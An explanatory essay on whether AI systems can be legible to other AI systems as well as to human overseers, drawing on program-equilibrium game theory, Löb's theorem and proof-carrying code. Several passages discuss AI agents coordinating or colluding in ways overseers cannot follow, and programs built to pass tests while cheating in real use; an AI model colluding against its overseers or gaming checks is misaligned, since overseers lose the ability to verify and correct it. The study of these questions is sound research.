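# Legibility to other AI systems and legibility to human overseers

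## What it means for a system to be legible, and to whom

In AI research, legibility is roughly how easily others can check or follow what an AI system does. Researchers who work on oversight want developers, regulators and users to see what a system is doing so that they can correct it. Those who work on cooperation between AI systems want one system to be able to confirm that another will keep its side of a bargain. Both groups talk about transparency, but whether progress for one is also progress for the other depends on who is checking the system and what they need to find out.

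Suppose that two rival firms, A and B, each have an AI agent running a warehouse. The agents agree to lend each other spare stock. Each can then keep the deal, or cheat by taking the other's stock and holding back its own. Each agent needs some assurance about the other, and the staff at each firm want to know what the agents agreed and why. The payoffs look like this, with A's first in each cell:

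| | B lends | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A lends** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A cheats** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B lends, A gets 3 by cheating and 2 by lending. If B cheats, A gets 0 by cheating and −1 by lending. Cheating is better for A by 1 whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 0, when they could have had 2 each by lending. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give the general condition, which is that the payoff is highest for cheating a cooperator, followed by cooperating together, cheating each other, and cooperating but being cheated.

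A promise from B changes nothing here. Less obviously, neither does certainty about B: if A's agent knew for sure that B would lend, its best move would still be to cheat. What helps is a link between the two choices. Duclaux and colleagues describe the commitment as "cooperate if and only if I can verify that you will cooperate". If B's agent follows that rule and verifies reliably, the 3 is off the table for A, whose remaining options are worth 2 and 0. (How two agents can both follow the rule without each waiting on the other is a puzzle in its own right.)

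The deal would hold just as well if B's agent confirmed A's good faith by a method that no employee of either firm understands.

### Reader, property, budget

A system's legibility is how well a particular reader can establish a particular property of it within a given amount of time and computation. The same system's legibility can therefore change with the reader, the property, or the time and computation available.

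Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition: a computing system is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. The same program can therefore be opaque to a warehouse manager and transparent to an engineer. Humphreys also had a stronger notion, for systems that an agent could not come to know at all. Zednik takes "could not" to mean practical limits of time, money and computing power, which better tools can ease. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes a 2011 wording of the stronger notion that places the obstacle in "the nature of" the agent. More time and better tools could help human overseers with practical limits, but not with an obstacle that comes from being human.

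*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to machine learning. It lists six roles that a reader can have, such as building a system, auditing it or living with its decisions, and allows that machines may increasingly fill them. B's agent is a machine reader and a peer, meaning another AI system that could be party to a deal. The staff at A are overseers, the people responsible for an AI system. A may well want to show them different things. The paper mentions a lender who worries that loan applicants will game a scoring model if they can interpret it too well, and A could have the same worry about letting its rival see the forecasts behind its lending.

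Whether a system is legible depends as much on what is being checked as on who is checking it. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a truthful system, whose statements match the world, from an honest one, whose statements match its own beliefs. Suppose A's agent tells B's agent that 40 pallets will be free on Friday. B's agent can check whether the claim is true by counting pallets on Friday. To check whether A's agent was honest, it would have to find a belief inside that agent, and it is far from clear what would count as finding one. Partly for that reason, Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard. They also point out that a system with something to gain from a falsehood could pass an honesty check by coming to believe it.

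Whether a system is legible can depend on how much searching its reader can do. A clear example is DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a program in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). DUPOC searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. To get DUPOC to cooperate, an opponent therefore has to "legibly cooperate", in a way that this particular search can verify. If the shortest proof that an opponent will cooperate is one character over the limit, DUPOC treats that opponent the same as one that would defect.

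Researchers who measure legibility disagree about which reader to have in mind. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) describes the existing definitions as inconsistent because some are based on whether a weak AI verifier can catch bad answers, and others on whether a person can follow the text, often with an AI judge in place of the person. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines legibility by whether a "typical, unaided human" can follow a model's chain of thought (the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer). Its rubric separately scores coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer needed. A chain of thought in the wrong language can get zero for legibility and full marks for coverage.

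Roytburg and colleagues instead measure whether a small model can reach the right answer when it sees only part of a larger model's reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models they compared, ranked 11th on their main score but first for not repeating itself. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also differ in their working definitions. A developer who calls a model legible conveys little without specifying the reader.

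### Verifying, predicting, understanding

A reader can also get a stronger or weaker grip on a system, and arguments about AI transparency often slide from one to another.

Verifying a claim means establishing that it is true, without needing to know why. B's agent might receive a proof that A's program releases stock whenever a request meets the agreed terms, and run it through a checker (a small trusted program that accepts or rejects proofs), which accepts it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, use "legibility" in a similar sense, to mean whether the reader can tell that an answer is correct, however the model reached it. They distinguish this from explainability, which is an account of the model's reasoning whether or not that reasoning is good, and note that either is possible without the other.

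Predicting an agent's behavior requires neither a proof nor an account of it. A manager at A who has watched the agent for a year may know that it lends freely in spring and lends less before Christmas. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) evaluates legibility at this level by testing how well a monitor with access to a model's outputs can predict specified properties of an agent's actions, such as whether an action might be harmful. These predictions are reliable only if the agent keeps behaving as it has, and a party with a motive to cheat can arrange for it not to. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if B can only try A's program on a set of test inputs, A can submit a program that behaves well on all of them and cheats on the rest. Testing deters this only if the program cannot distinguish a test from real use.

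Understanding a system means being able to explain how it works and predict what it will do in new cases. An engineer at A understands the agent if she can explain that it sets its lending limit from next month's expected demand, and can use this to predict what it would do in a port strike, which it has never encountered. Seeing all the parts is not enough for this, since, as Zednik observes, developers typically have every parameter value of their networks and are often the first to ask for an explanation. Even if she understands the agent, her understanding may not be what B wants, because she can be right about how the agent works in general and still be unable to guarantee that no unusual request will make it misbehave.

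### How good a check has to be

A check is complete if it passes every system that has the property in question, and sound if it passes no system that lacks it. Logicians apply the same words to a proof system, which is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every statement that holds under all interpretations that fit its axioms.

Soundness protects firm B. Duclaux and colleagues use it to show that a program like DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that cheats it. Incompleteness can still harm both firms. If B's agent finds no proof that A will lend, it holds back its stock, even though the failed search doesn't prove that A will cheat. The firms can therefore miss a deal that both would have kept.

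When the checker is a language model or a person, completeness and soundness become matters of degree. Kirchner and colleagues settle for a verifier that accepts most correct answers and rarely accepts wrong ones written to fool it. The wrong answers come from models of the same family as the honest one, after limited optimisation. That seems reasonable to measure, but it tests soundness only against the attacks that somebody tried.

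The warehouse payoffs allow a rough calculation of how much error in the check a deal can tolerate. Suppose B's agent lends exactly when A's program passes its check. An honest program passes with probability *c*, and the check catches a cheating one with probability *s*. If A submits an honest program, its expected payoff is 2*c* − (1 − *c*), or 3*c* − 1. If A submits a cheating one, its expected payoff is 3(1 − *s*). A does at least as well by being honest when *c* + *s* is 4/3 or more. If the check passes every honest program, it needs to catch only one cheating program in three. If it wrongly rejects one honest program in five, it has to catch a little over half the cheating ones. A check that ignores the program and passes at random always has *c* + *s* = 1, which is too low. If the payoff for successful cheating were 6 instead of 3, even a check that passed every honest program would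 have to catch two cheating programs in three.

### Peers, people, both, neither

Since the reader is part of the definition, a system can be legible to peers and illegible to overseers, or the other way round.

CliqueBot, which Duclaux and colleagues take from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz, is legible to both a peer and a manager. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, character for character, and cheats otherwise. If both warehouses run CliqueBot, each firm gets 2, and a firm that switches to anything else gets at most 0. A peer can check this with a string comparison, and a manager can understand it from a one-sentence description. The drawback is very poor completeness. If B's programmers rename a single variable, the two agents cheat each other even though both are well-meaning.

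A system can be readable by its peers but not by people. Suppose A's agent supplies a proof of several million steps. A checker accepts it in seconds, but nobody at either firm could read it in a lifetime. People already have trouble with much smaller cases. Duclaux and colleagues analyse proof-searching programs that are only a few lines long, yet they describe the arguments about what these programs do to each other as "laborious and error-prone by hand", and moved those arguments into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof.

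The reverse case, in which a system is legible to people but not to its peers, can arise from differences in access. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison because the developers' interfaces give outside users only summaries of the models' reasoning. Staff at the developer can presumably read the original, but another company's AI system cannot, however capable it is. A could run its warehouse agent in the same way, with full logs for its managers and a digest for its rival, but the digest is a poor basis for a deal if A can change what the agent does without changing the digest. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each side can always swap in a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are those of the original game, which for the warehouses means that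 both cheat.

Large neural networks may be legible neither to other AI systems nor to human overseers. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä's 2020 survey of ways advanced AI systems might bind themselves to agreements, suggests that very complex networks could stay inscrutable even to much more capable agents. Leskelä points out that humans have some 86 billion neurons each, but despite years of work and a complete wiring diagram, they still mostly could not explain the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302. The analogy is imperfect because a worm's wiring diagram leaves out things that a network's weights include, such as the strength of each connection. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a more capable reader will always be able to understand a network.

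### Where the question came from

The idea that AI systems might cooperate by inspecting one another predates the systems now in use. Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (July 2008), posted to SL4, a mailing list for discussing advanced AI, compares two AIs that want to cooperate with two corporations choosing between a trade and a merger. The AIs could build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and hand over everything they own to it. Each would have to verify the new system only once, while they were building it, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. This is a point about budget in the four-part definition, because the two AIs inspect the system when inspection takes the least effort.

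Dai considered people more directly in the 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. An AI that allows humans to shut it down or alter it could seemingly not merge with one that does not. Dai concluded that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. This is a reason to doubt that what other AIs want from a system will automatically match what its overseers want.

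Leskelä considered current machine learning, where training produces systems that nobody writes line by line. Later systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read, but for the systems expected sooner, Leskelä wrote that the relation between interpretability and the transparency that supports commitments "is not well defined". Being able to interpret an agent's decisions does not seem to make it possible to simulate or verify them in a particular negotiation, especially when one side is much more capable than the other. Leskelä was writing about deals among AI systems, and discussed whether they could make credible commitments to humans only in a footnote.

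## Programs that cooperate by proving facts about each other

If A's warehouse agent lends only after verifying that B's agent will lend, and B's agent follows the same rule, each seems to be stuck waiting for the other. But logicians have shown that both agents lend if they are programs that can read each other's source code. Their argument also shows that one system has to establish little about another before a deal can hold.

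### Submitting a program instead of a move

Suppose each firm submits a program instead of choosing whether to lend or cheat. Each program receives the other's source code and then lends or cheats, with the same payoffs as before. In 2004 Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the choices are programs, meaning that neither owner would gain by submitting a different program while the other program stays the same.

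In the original game, A's decision to cheat has no effect on what B does. Here A can cheat only by submitting a program that cheats, and B's program reads it before acting. CliqueBot uses this by lending only to exact copies of itself. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit the idea to J. V. Howard and R. P. McAfee, who each described such a program before Tennenholtz did. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two CliqueBots cheat each other if they are written in different languages, such as C++ and Python. A firm could give its program a list of approved source codes, but somebody would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect, because they want programs that can assess an unfamiliar program without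 help. The staff at A might prefer a list, since they would write it and could read it.

A's program could instead run B's program to see what it does. If B's program does the same, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a fix in which each program has a small probability of acting without simulating the other, so the chain eventually stops. Proponents of this approach consider it sturdier than the proof-based one.

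Readable source code makes mutual lending stable, but both firms may still cheat, whichever programs are available. If both submit a program that always cheats, neither gains by switching, because the other's program will cheat regardless of the code it reads. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the original game in which players do not randomise is also a program equilibrium.

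### Why two suspicious programs lend

DUPOC cheats unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it can cooperate with programs that are not copies of it. (Barasz and colleagues studied a version with no limit on proof length, which they call FairBot.) The outcome is harder to see when DUPOC meets a copy of itself. Each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which seems to require the other to have already found a proof about the first, and so on without end. No proof of limited length could contain that whole chain, so it looks as if both searches will fail and both programs will cheat.

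Critch reports that he got this wrong at first, as did all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked. Critch, Dennis and Russell later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% expected the search to run out (*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*).

Both copies find a proof and lend, as long as the length limit is high enough. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. These systems can express statements about their own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols and a number can encode any string. For a statement S, □S means "S has a proof". By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove □S → S ("if S has a proof, then S is true"), it can prove S.

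The condition is stronger than it sounds, as Critch illustrates with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If a system proved "if the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. So a sound system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway.

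The code of the two programs satisfies the condition of Löb's theorem. Let L be the statement "both programs lend". If L had a proof, each program's search would find a proof that the other lends, and the code would then make it lend. Hence □L → L, and the formal system can prove this from the code alone. This step only supposes that L has a proof, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes explicit. By Löb's theorem, L then has an actual proof, so the searches succeed and both programs lend.

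Critch, Dennis and Russell sketch a version of the theorem for this case. It uses a sentence, Ψ, that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, then both programs lend." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.

1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can then also prove that Ψ has a proof, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. Ψ says that lending follows from this, so the system can prove that both programs lend.
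2. The code turns a proof that both programs lend into actual lending. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs lend.
3. Step 2 is exactly what Ψ says, so the reasoning up to here is a proof of Ψ.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and by step 2 both programs lend.

Neither program has to go first, because knowing what each would do if it had a proof is enough to construct one.

The same logic can produce the bad outcome. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") lends unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cheat. Two CUPODs with a high enough limit cheat each other, even though CUPOD seems more generous than DUPOC. They cheat because a proof of cheating would make itself true. When DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC cheats and CUPOD lends. Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured this, and Duclaux and colleagues proved it for their formal system.

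Unlike CliqueBots, two DUPOC-like programs can cooperate even if they differ in nearly everything except how they respond to a proof. Critch calls a program "G-fair" if it always cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, where the permitted length of the proof grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two G-fair programs cooperate once their proof-length limits are high enough. Barasz and colleagues show that, without length limits, the two programs can even use logical systems that contradict each other, provided that both systems can prove everything in some shared, weaker system that is strong enough for the argument. A and B could therefore hire programmers who never speak to each other and still end up lending.

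### How long a proof the programs can afford

The results so far assume a high enough limit on proof length. Critch, Dennis and Russell match CUPOD against a program that always cheats. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cannot write out the obvious proof that its opponent will cheat, so it lends and loses its stock. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and cheats too. Two DUPOCs with tiny limits cheat each other only because neither can search far enough.

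Raising the limit eventually works because the necessary proof grows much more slowly than the limit. The proof has to mention the limit, but in binary a thousand takes 10 digits and a billion takes only 30. Critch used this to derive a version of Löb's theorem for proofs with a limited number of characters. It guarantees that two DUPOCs cooperate once the limit is above some threshold, but nobody has calculated a useful value for that threshold. Levine lists finding such a value as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak logical system and two specific programs.

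In 2026, Levine was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check a list of open problems when the model found a gap in the theorem's published 2019 proof. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July, and Duclaux and colleagues have since checked a version by computer, as part of about 159,000 lines of mostly machine-written proof.

Even if the threshold were known, the search would still take a lot of computation. In the simplest design, DUPOC tries every string of symbols in alphabetical order until it finds a valid proof. With just two symbols, there are about 10^90 strings of length 300, and 300 characters is only about fifty words of English. Critch, Dennis and Russell reply that the order of the search doesn't affect the argument, so the programs could try the right proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. They conjectured that an ordinary computer could run two DUPOCs with a smarter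 search. Four years later, Duclaux and colleagues still described the full search as computationally impractical, and they proved theorems about what their programs do instead of running them.

A subtler problem arises when one program's action depends on another program's search failing. Suppose DUPOC meets DBot, which simulates how its opponent treats a program that always cheats, and then does the opposite. DUPOC finds no proof that the cheater will lend, so it cheats too, and DBot therefore lends to DUPOC. To discover this, DUPOC would have to prove, within its limit, that its own search against the cheater fails up to that limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving a search fails can require a longer proof than the search allows. Whether the proof is short enough in cases like this one depends on an unsolved problem about how briefly a formal system can prove that it contains no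 short contradictions.

That open problem also affects attempts to improve on DUPOC. DUPOC lends to programs that lend to everyone, which earns it 2 when cheating them would earn 3. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would cheat a program that always cheats. With unlimited proofs, two copies of PrudentBot lend to each other. In the bounded version that Duclaux and colleagues built, two copies lend to each other if the certificates fit within the limit and cheat each other if they don't.

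### When each side sees only part of the other

Firms rarely hand over their complete source code. They might let a rival query an agent without seeing inside it, or reveal only which company's model the agent is based on. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program on a list that both sides know. A "transparency map" determines which belief each possible opponent produces. If the map always assigns probability 1 to the true program, the game is the one Tennenholtz described. If it produces the same belief whatever the opponent submits, the firms are again just choosing whether to lend or cheat.

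Each program needs a rule for acting on a belief. Under the paper's rule, a program works out what it would do against each candidate, adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would lend to, and lends if the total reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes the program more cautious. Suppose B's DUPOC receives a belief that assigns probability 0.7 to A having submitted DUPOC and 0.3 to A having submitted a program that always cheats. It lends with a threshold of 0.6 and cheats with a threshold of 0.8. This version of DUPOC can be wrong, and may lend to a program that cheats it.

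The theorem that look-alike programs leave only the ordinary game's outcomes assumes a condition called undetectable deviations. A player has them if, for every program it might submit and every belief it might receive, it can obtain either action by substituting a program that the opponent could not distinguish from the original. This condition rules out mutual lending in equilibrium. Suppose that both warehouses lend in equilibrium, and that A replaces its program with a look-alike that cheats. B's program receives the same belief as before, so it still lends, and A now gets 3 instead of 2. Since A gains by switching, the original pair was not an equilibrium.

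The deal fails if even one party is opaque. In the appendix, Duclaux and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium without randomisation, a player with undetectable deviations must be making its best reply to the other's action. For the warehouses, the best reply is always to cheat. If only A is opaque, A cheats, and B does better by submitting a program that always cheats than by lending to A, so both get 0 even though anyone can read B's code.

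The condition is strong because it requires a suitable look-alike for every program. Most real cases would fall between that and full disclosure, and the theorem does not cover them.

### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues worked out how each of eight programs plays against the others when all share a sufficiently high proof limit, and scored the results with the warehouse payoffs. CooperateBot always lends and DefectBot always cheats. The last column shows what each program earns against DUPOC.

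| Program | Rule | Payoff against DUPOC |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always lends | 2 |
| DefectBot | Always cheats | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | Treats its opponent as the opponent treats CooperateBot | 2 |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what its opponent does to DefectBot | −1 |
| OBot | Lends only if its opponent lends to both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 |
| EBot | Cheats opponents that lend to DefectBot; lends to others that lend to CooperateBot or to a program that mirrors them | −1 |
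| DUPOC | Cheats unless it proves that its opponent lends | 2 |
| CUPOD | Lends unless it proves that its opponent cheats | −1 |

The entries for DBot and EBot assume that the proof that a search failed does not fit within the limit. No program in the table earns more than 2 against DUPOC, so a firm whose rival submits DUPOC can do no better than submit DUPOC too.

The researchers found 21 extreme equilibria under full transparency, meaning the corner points from which all the other equilibria can be mixed. In 16 of them both firms always lend, and in four both always cheat. In the remaining one, each firm picks at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, both lend 11 times out of 18, and the average payoff is 1.5. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every equilibrium with full cooperation, always with a probability of at least 1/9.

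Programs may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists, so the researchers also simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those with above-average payoffs become more common. They started 1,000 populations from random mixtures, and all of them ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DUPOC survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. The three do equally well together, but they differ in how well they resist new programs. DefectBot can invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots, but no program in the library earns more against a population of DUPOCs than DUPOC itself.

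They then reduced the transparency, using two sorts of signal. A behavioural signal gives more probability to programs that act like the true one against the eight opponents, and a syntactic signal to programs with source code similar to the true one's. To compare the signals, the paper measures transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Eight equally likely programs give 3 bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.48 means the signal removes about 1.4 bits.

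For each caution level, this table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution level | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a behavioural signal and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual cheating. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual cheating remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no population at or above the threshold settles on it. Below the threshold, populations settle on cheating except in three narrow ranges with the behavioural signal. In those ranges they cycle among four programs, and both sides lend about a fifth of the time.

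Duclaux and colleagues are right that more transparency brings more cooperation in this setting, but at any one caution level the increase comes in a single step. Their summary graph rises gradually because it averages over six caution levels whose steps fall in different places. The table also suggests that the kind of information a signal reveals matters, not just the amount. Cautious programs needed more information when it was about source code than when it was about behaviour, and the reverse was true of less cautious programs.

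### What eight programs can show

The experiment shows that cooperation doesn't always need full transparency. In this library, programs that require 80% confidence can cooperate with less than half the information, so a gap in what B can see doesn't always give A enough room to cheat.

The thresholds, such as a transparency of 0.48, are specific to these eight programs and payoffs, and there is no reason to expect the same figures for two real systems. Both sides in the model also know the complete list of possible opponents, which no company would know when dealing with a stranger's AI system.

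The library also contains no program designed to look like DUPOC and cheat. People would write such programs to exploit real signals, and the theorem about undetectable deviations describes what happens if the imitation is good enough to escape detection. The paper includes something close to an adversarial test, but only with full transparency. With two added programs that each cooperate with everything except one named target, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation, and most of the rest were stuck in mutual cheating. One of the added programs cooperates with DefectBot but cheats DUPOC, which helps DefectBot survive. With a library of twelve programs, the figure returned to 100%.

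The main result also depends partly on the unsolved problem about failed searches. If the certificates do fit within the limit, DUPOC cooperates with DBot and EBot, and 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation under full transparency. Under partial transparency, full cooperation still emerges when transparency is high. At the higher caution levels, however, it is also an equilibrium in some low ranges of transparency, followed by ranges where it is not, so the researchers do not claim a single threshold in this case. More transparency therefore leads to more cooperation if the certificates do not fit, but only roughly so if they do.

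### The one fact a peer needs

DUPOC searches for a proof that the other program lends when run on DUPOC's source code. Such a proof does not show why the program lends, how it treats anyone else, or what its owner is trying to achieve. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC all pass the check, although they would run a warehouse very differently. The manager of a firm that uses CooperateBot would badly want to know that it also lends to DefectBot and will keep losing stock to any cheat. B's agent has no use for that information, at least if its only goal is to get loans.

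In this setting, a peer can get everything it needs from a fact that gives the overseer very little information. The proof also does not cover much of what "lend" involves. The game has only two actions, and somebody chose their labels in advance. A manager would ask how much stock is being lent, at what price, and whether a competition regulator would object. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation to model AI agents colluding against the people who oversee them.

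There is some reason to expect people to benefit anyway. DUPOC cooperates only when it can verify that the other program will cooperate, so, as Critch, Dennis and Russell point out, a program made of tangled "spaghetti code" may get no cooperation even if it would have cooperated itself. DUPOC also cooperates with other programs that reward easily verified cooperation, so a population containing DUPOCs might shift towards verifiable programs. They leave the conditions for this as an open problem. If the shift happened and programmers responded by writing simpler code, A's staff would find their own agent easier to follow. But only one fact has to be easy to prove, so a firm could instead leave the tangled code as it is and supply a ready-made proof for the other program to try first.

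Human overseers can use the same proof technique as peer agents. A's staff could search for a proof that their agent never lends more than 100 pallets, and they would not need to understand the agent any better than B does. However, they could only get answers this way to questions they had thought to ask.

### Short enough to read

People can understand both the programs in this literature and the reasoning behind their cooperation. DUPOC is about five lines of code, and a patient manager could read all eight programs in the library in one short sitting. To explain the reasoning, Critch, Dennis and Russell imagine two institutions that inspect each other's policies and staff, attach the records, and sign a statement that they are going to cooperate. If each already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, the statement is self-fulfilling. Whether the formal proof can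 take quite that direct a form was another of their open problems.

Yet being able to read a program's code has not always been enough to predict what it will do, even for the specialists who wrote it. The same paper introduces DIMCID, a program of a few lines that cheats if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's cheating. In an exercise marked "easy", the paper states that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, given a high enough limit on its proof search, DIMCID cheats everyone. In logic, "if I cooperate, you cheat" counts as true whenever "I cooperate" is false. A proof of that statement would make DIMCID cheat, which would make the statement true. Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

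Neural networks are much harder to prove facts about, because their behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights rather than short source code. DUPOC could in principle be given those weights, but it would then have to find a formal proof of how the network acts, and nobody in this literature has shown how to do that for a large model. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains before the theory can be applied to realistic safety problems, and that the main obstacle is the gap between their toy programs and large language models. They hope that mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, will identify features that other agents can reason about.

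Critch, Dennis and Russell are more optimistic about how far the results extend. They argue that the agents need not use formal logic, as long as they can represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and refer to those derivations and the resources they use. They expect any generally intelligent system to be able to do this. They also show that a version of DUPOC that requires only a probability *q* of cooperation from its opponent, and then cooperates with probability *q* itself, ends in mutual cooperation at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, or 90% when *q* = 0.95.

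DUPOC is safe because its formal system proves only true statements. Two language models that each predicted the other's cooperation would lack that guarantee, since a model can be confidently wrong about another model, and the other model's owner can try to cause the error. Levine suggests logical induction as a possible middle way. It assigns probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved and updates them as proofs come in. An agent using it could act on partial confidence, but it would sometimes cooperate with an agent that cheats.

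## Proofs that machines can check and people cannot follow

DUPOC receives its opponent's code and has to search for a proof about it. Firm A could spare B's agent this search by sending a proof along with its program. B's agent would then only have to check the proof, which is usually far easier than finding one. Computer scientists developed this method in the 1990s for operating systems that had to run programs written by strangers.

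### Programs that carry their own proofs

Many operating systems let an application install a packet filter, a small program that picks out the network messages the application wants. The filter runs fastest in the core of the operating system, but a faulty or hostile one could do a lot of damage there. The usual precaution was to make people write filters in a restricted language and check each memory access while the filter ran, which slowed it down. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the author of a filter should prove in advance that it was safe. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), gives the technical details:

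1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each.
2. The producer writes a program and runs a tool that works through its instructions and builds a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the program.
4. The receiver runs the same tool on the program, gets the formula for itself, and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that formula.
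5. If the proof passes, the receiver runs the program as often as it likes without further checks.

Because of step 4, the receiver doesn't have to trust the producer. If somebody tampers with the program, the formula normally changes and the old proof no longer proves it. If the proof is still valid for the altered program, that program is safe too. A digital signature would show only who wrote or approved the program, and Necula points out that trusted people can make mistakes or act maliciously.

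The check was also fast. Necula and Lee report that it took 1 to 3 milliseconds per filter and was needed only once. According to Necula, the filters then ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in the restricted language. Producing the proofs was the hard part, and Necula doubted that his method for doing so would scale to programs of realistic size.

If the warehouses used this method, B would publish a policy requiring A's program to release stock whenever a request meets the agreed terms, and A would send a program with a proof that it complies. B's agent wouldn't have to judge whether A is honest or competent, and it would learn little about A's program.

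A proof that a program is safe can leave out whether its result is correct. Necula's main example is a function that adds up the integers in a list. The proof guarantees that the function reads only valid memory and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer. It doesn't guarantee that the integer is the sum, so a function that returned zero for every list, or one that never finished, could pass the same check. That is acceptable for a host that wants to protect its memory, but not for anyone who needs the total.

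### What the receiver still has to trust

Necula's receiver has to trust its own policy and the program that checks the proofs. He notes that the checking rules are simple enough for a basic checker to fit into a couple of pages of code. But the tool that turns a program into a formula matters just as much, because a mistake in it leads the sender to prove the wrong formula and the receiver to check that same wrong formula. In one commercial version, that tool had 23,000 lines of C.

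Proof assistants apply the same division of labour to mathematics. They are programs that check definitions, theorems and proofs written in a formal language. Authors who use the proof assistant Lean rarely write out every logical step. They call automated procedures to fill in the steps or have an AI model write the proof. Lean converts the result into a complete proof in its basic language and passes it to the kernel, a program of several thousand lines that accepts only steps allowed by a fixed set of rules. A bug in an automated procedure can waste an author's time, but it can't get a false theorem past a correct kernel. Programmers have written independent kernels for Lean, so readers can check a proof with more than one.

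The kernel does not protect against bad axioms or missing proofs. Anyone writing a proof can add axioms, and a bad enough one makes anything provable. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof and lets Lean accept the rest of the file with a warning. Careful authors therefore report which axioms they use and whether their code contains "sorry". Duclaux and colleagues, for instance, state that their code contains no "sorry" and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

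The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, for convenience. A statement involving division can therefore be true in Lean for a reason that would surprise someone reading it as ordinary arithmetic.

### Proofs that nobody will read

The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by showing that every map contains at least one arrangement from a list of nearly 2,000, and that none of these arrangements could occur in the smallest map that needed five colours, so no map needs five. A computer spent over 1,000 hours checking the arrangements, and nobody could repeat that by hand.

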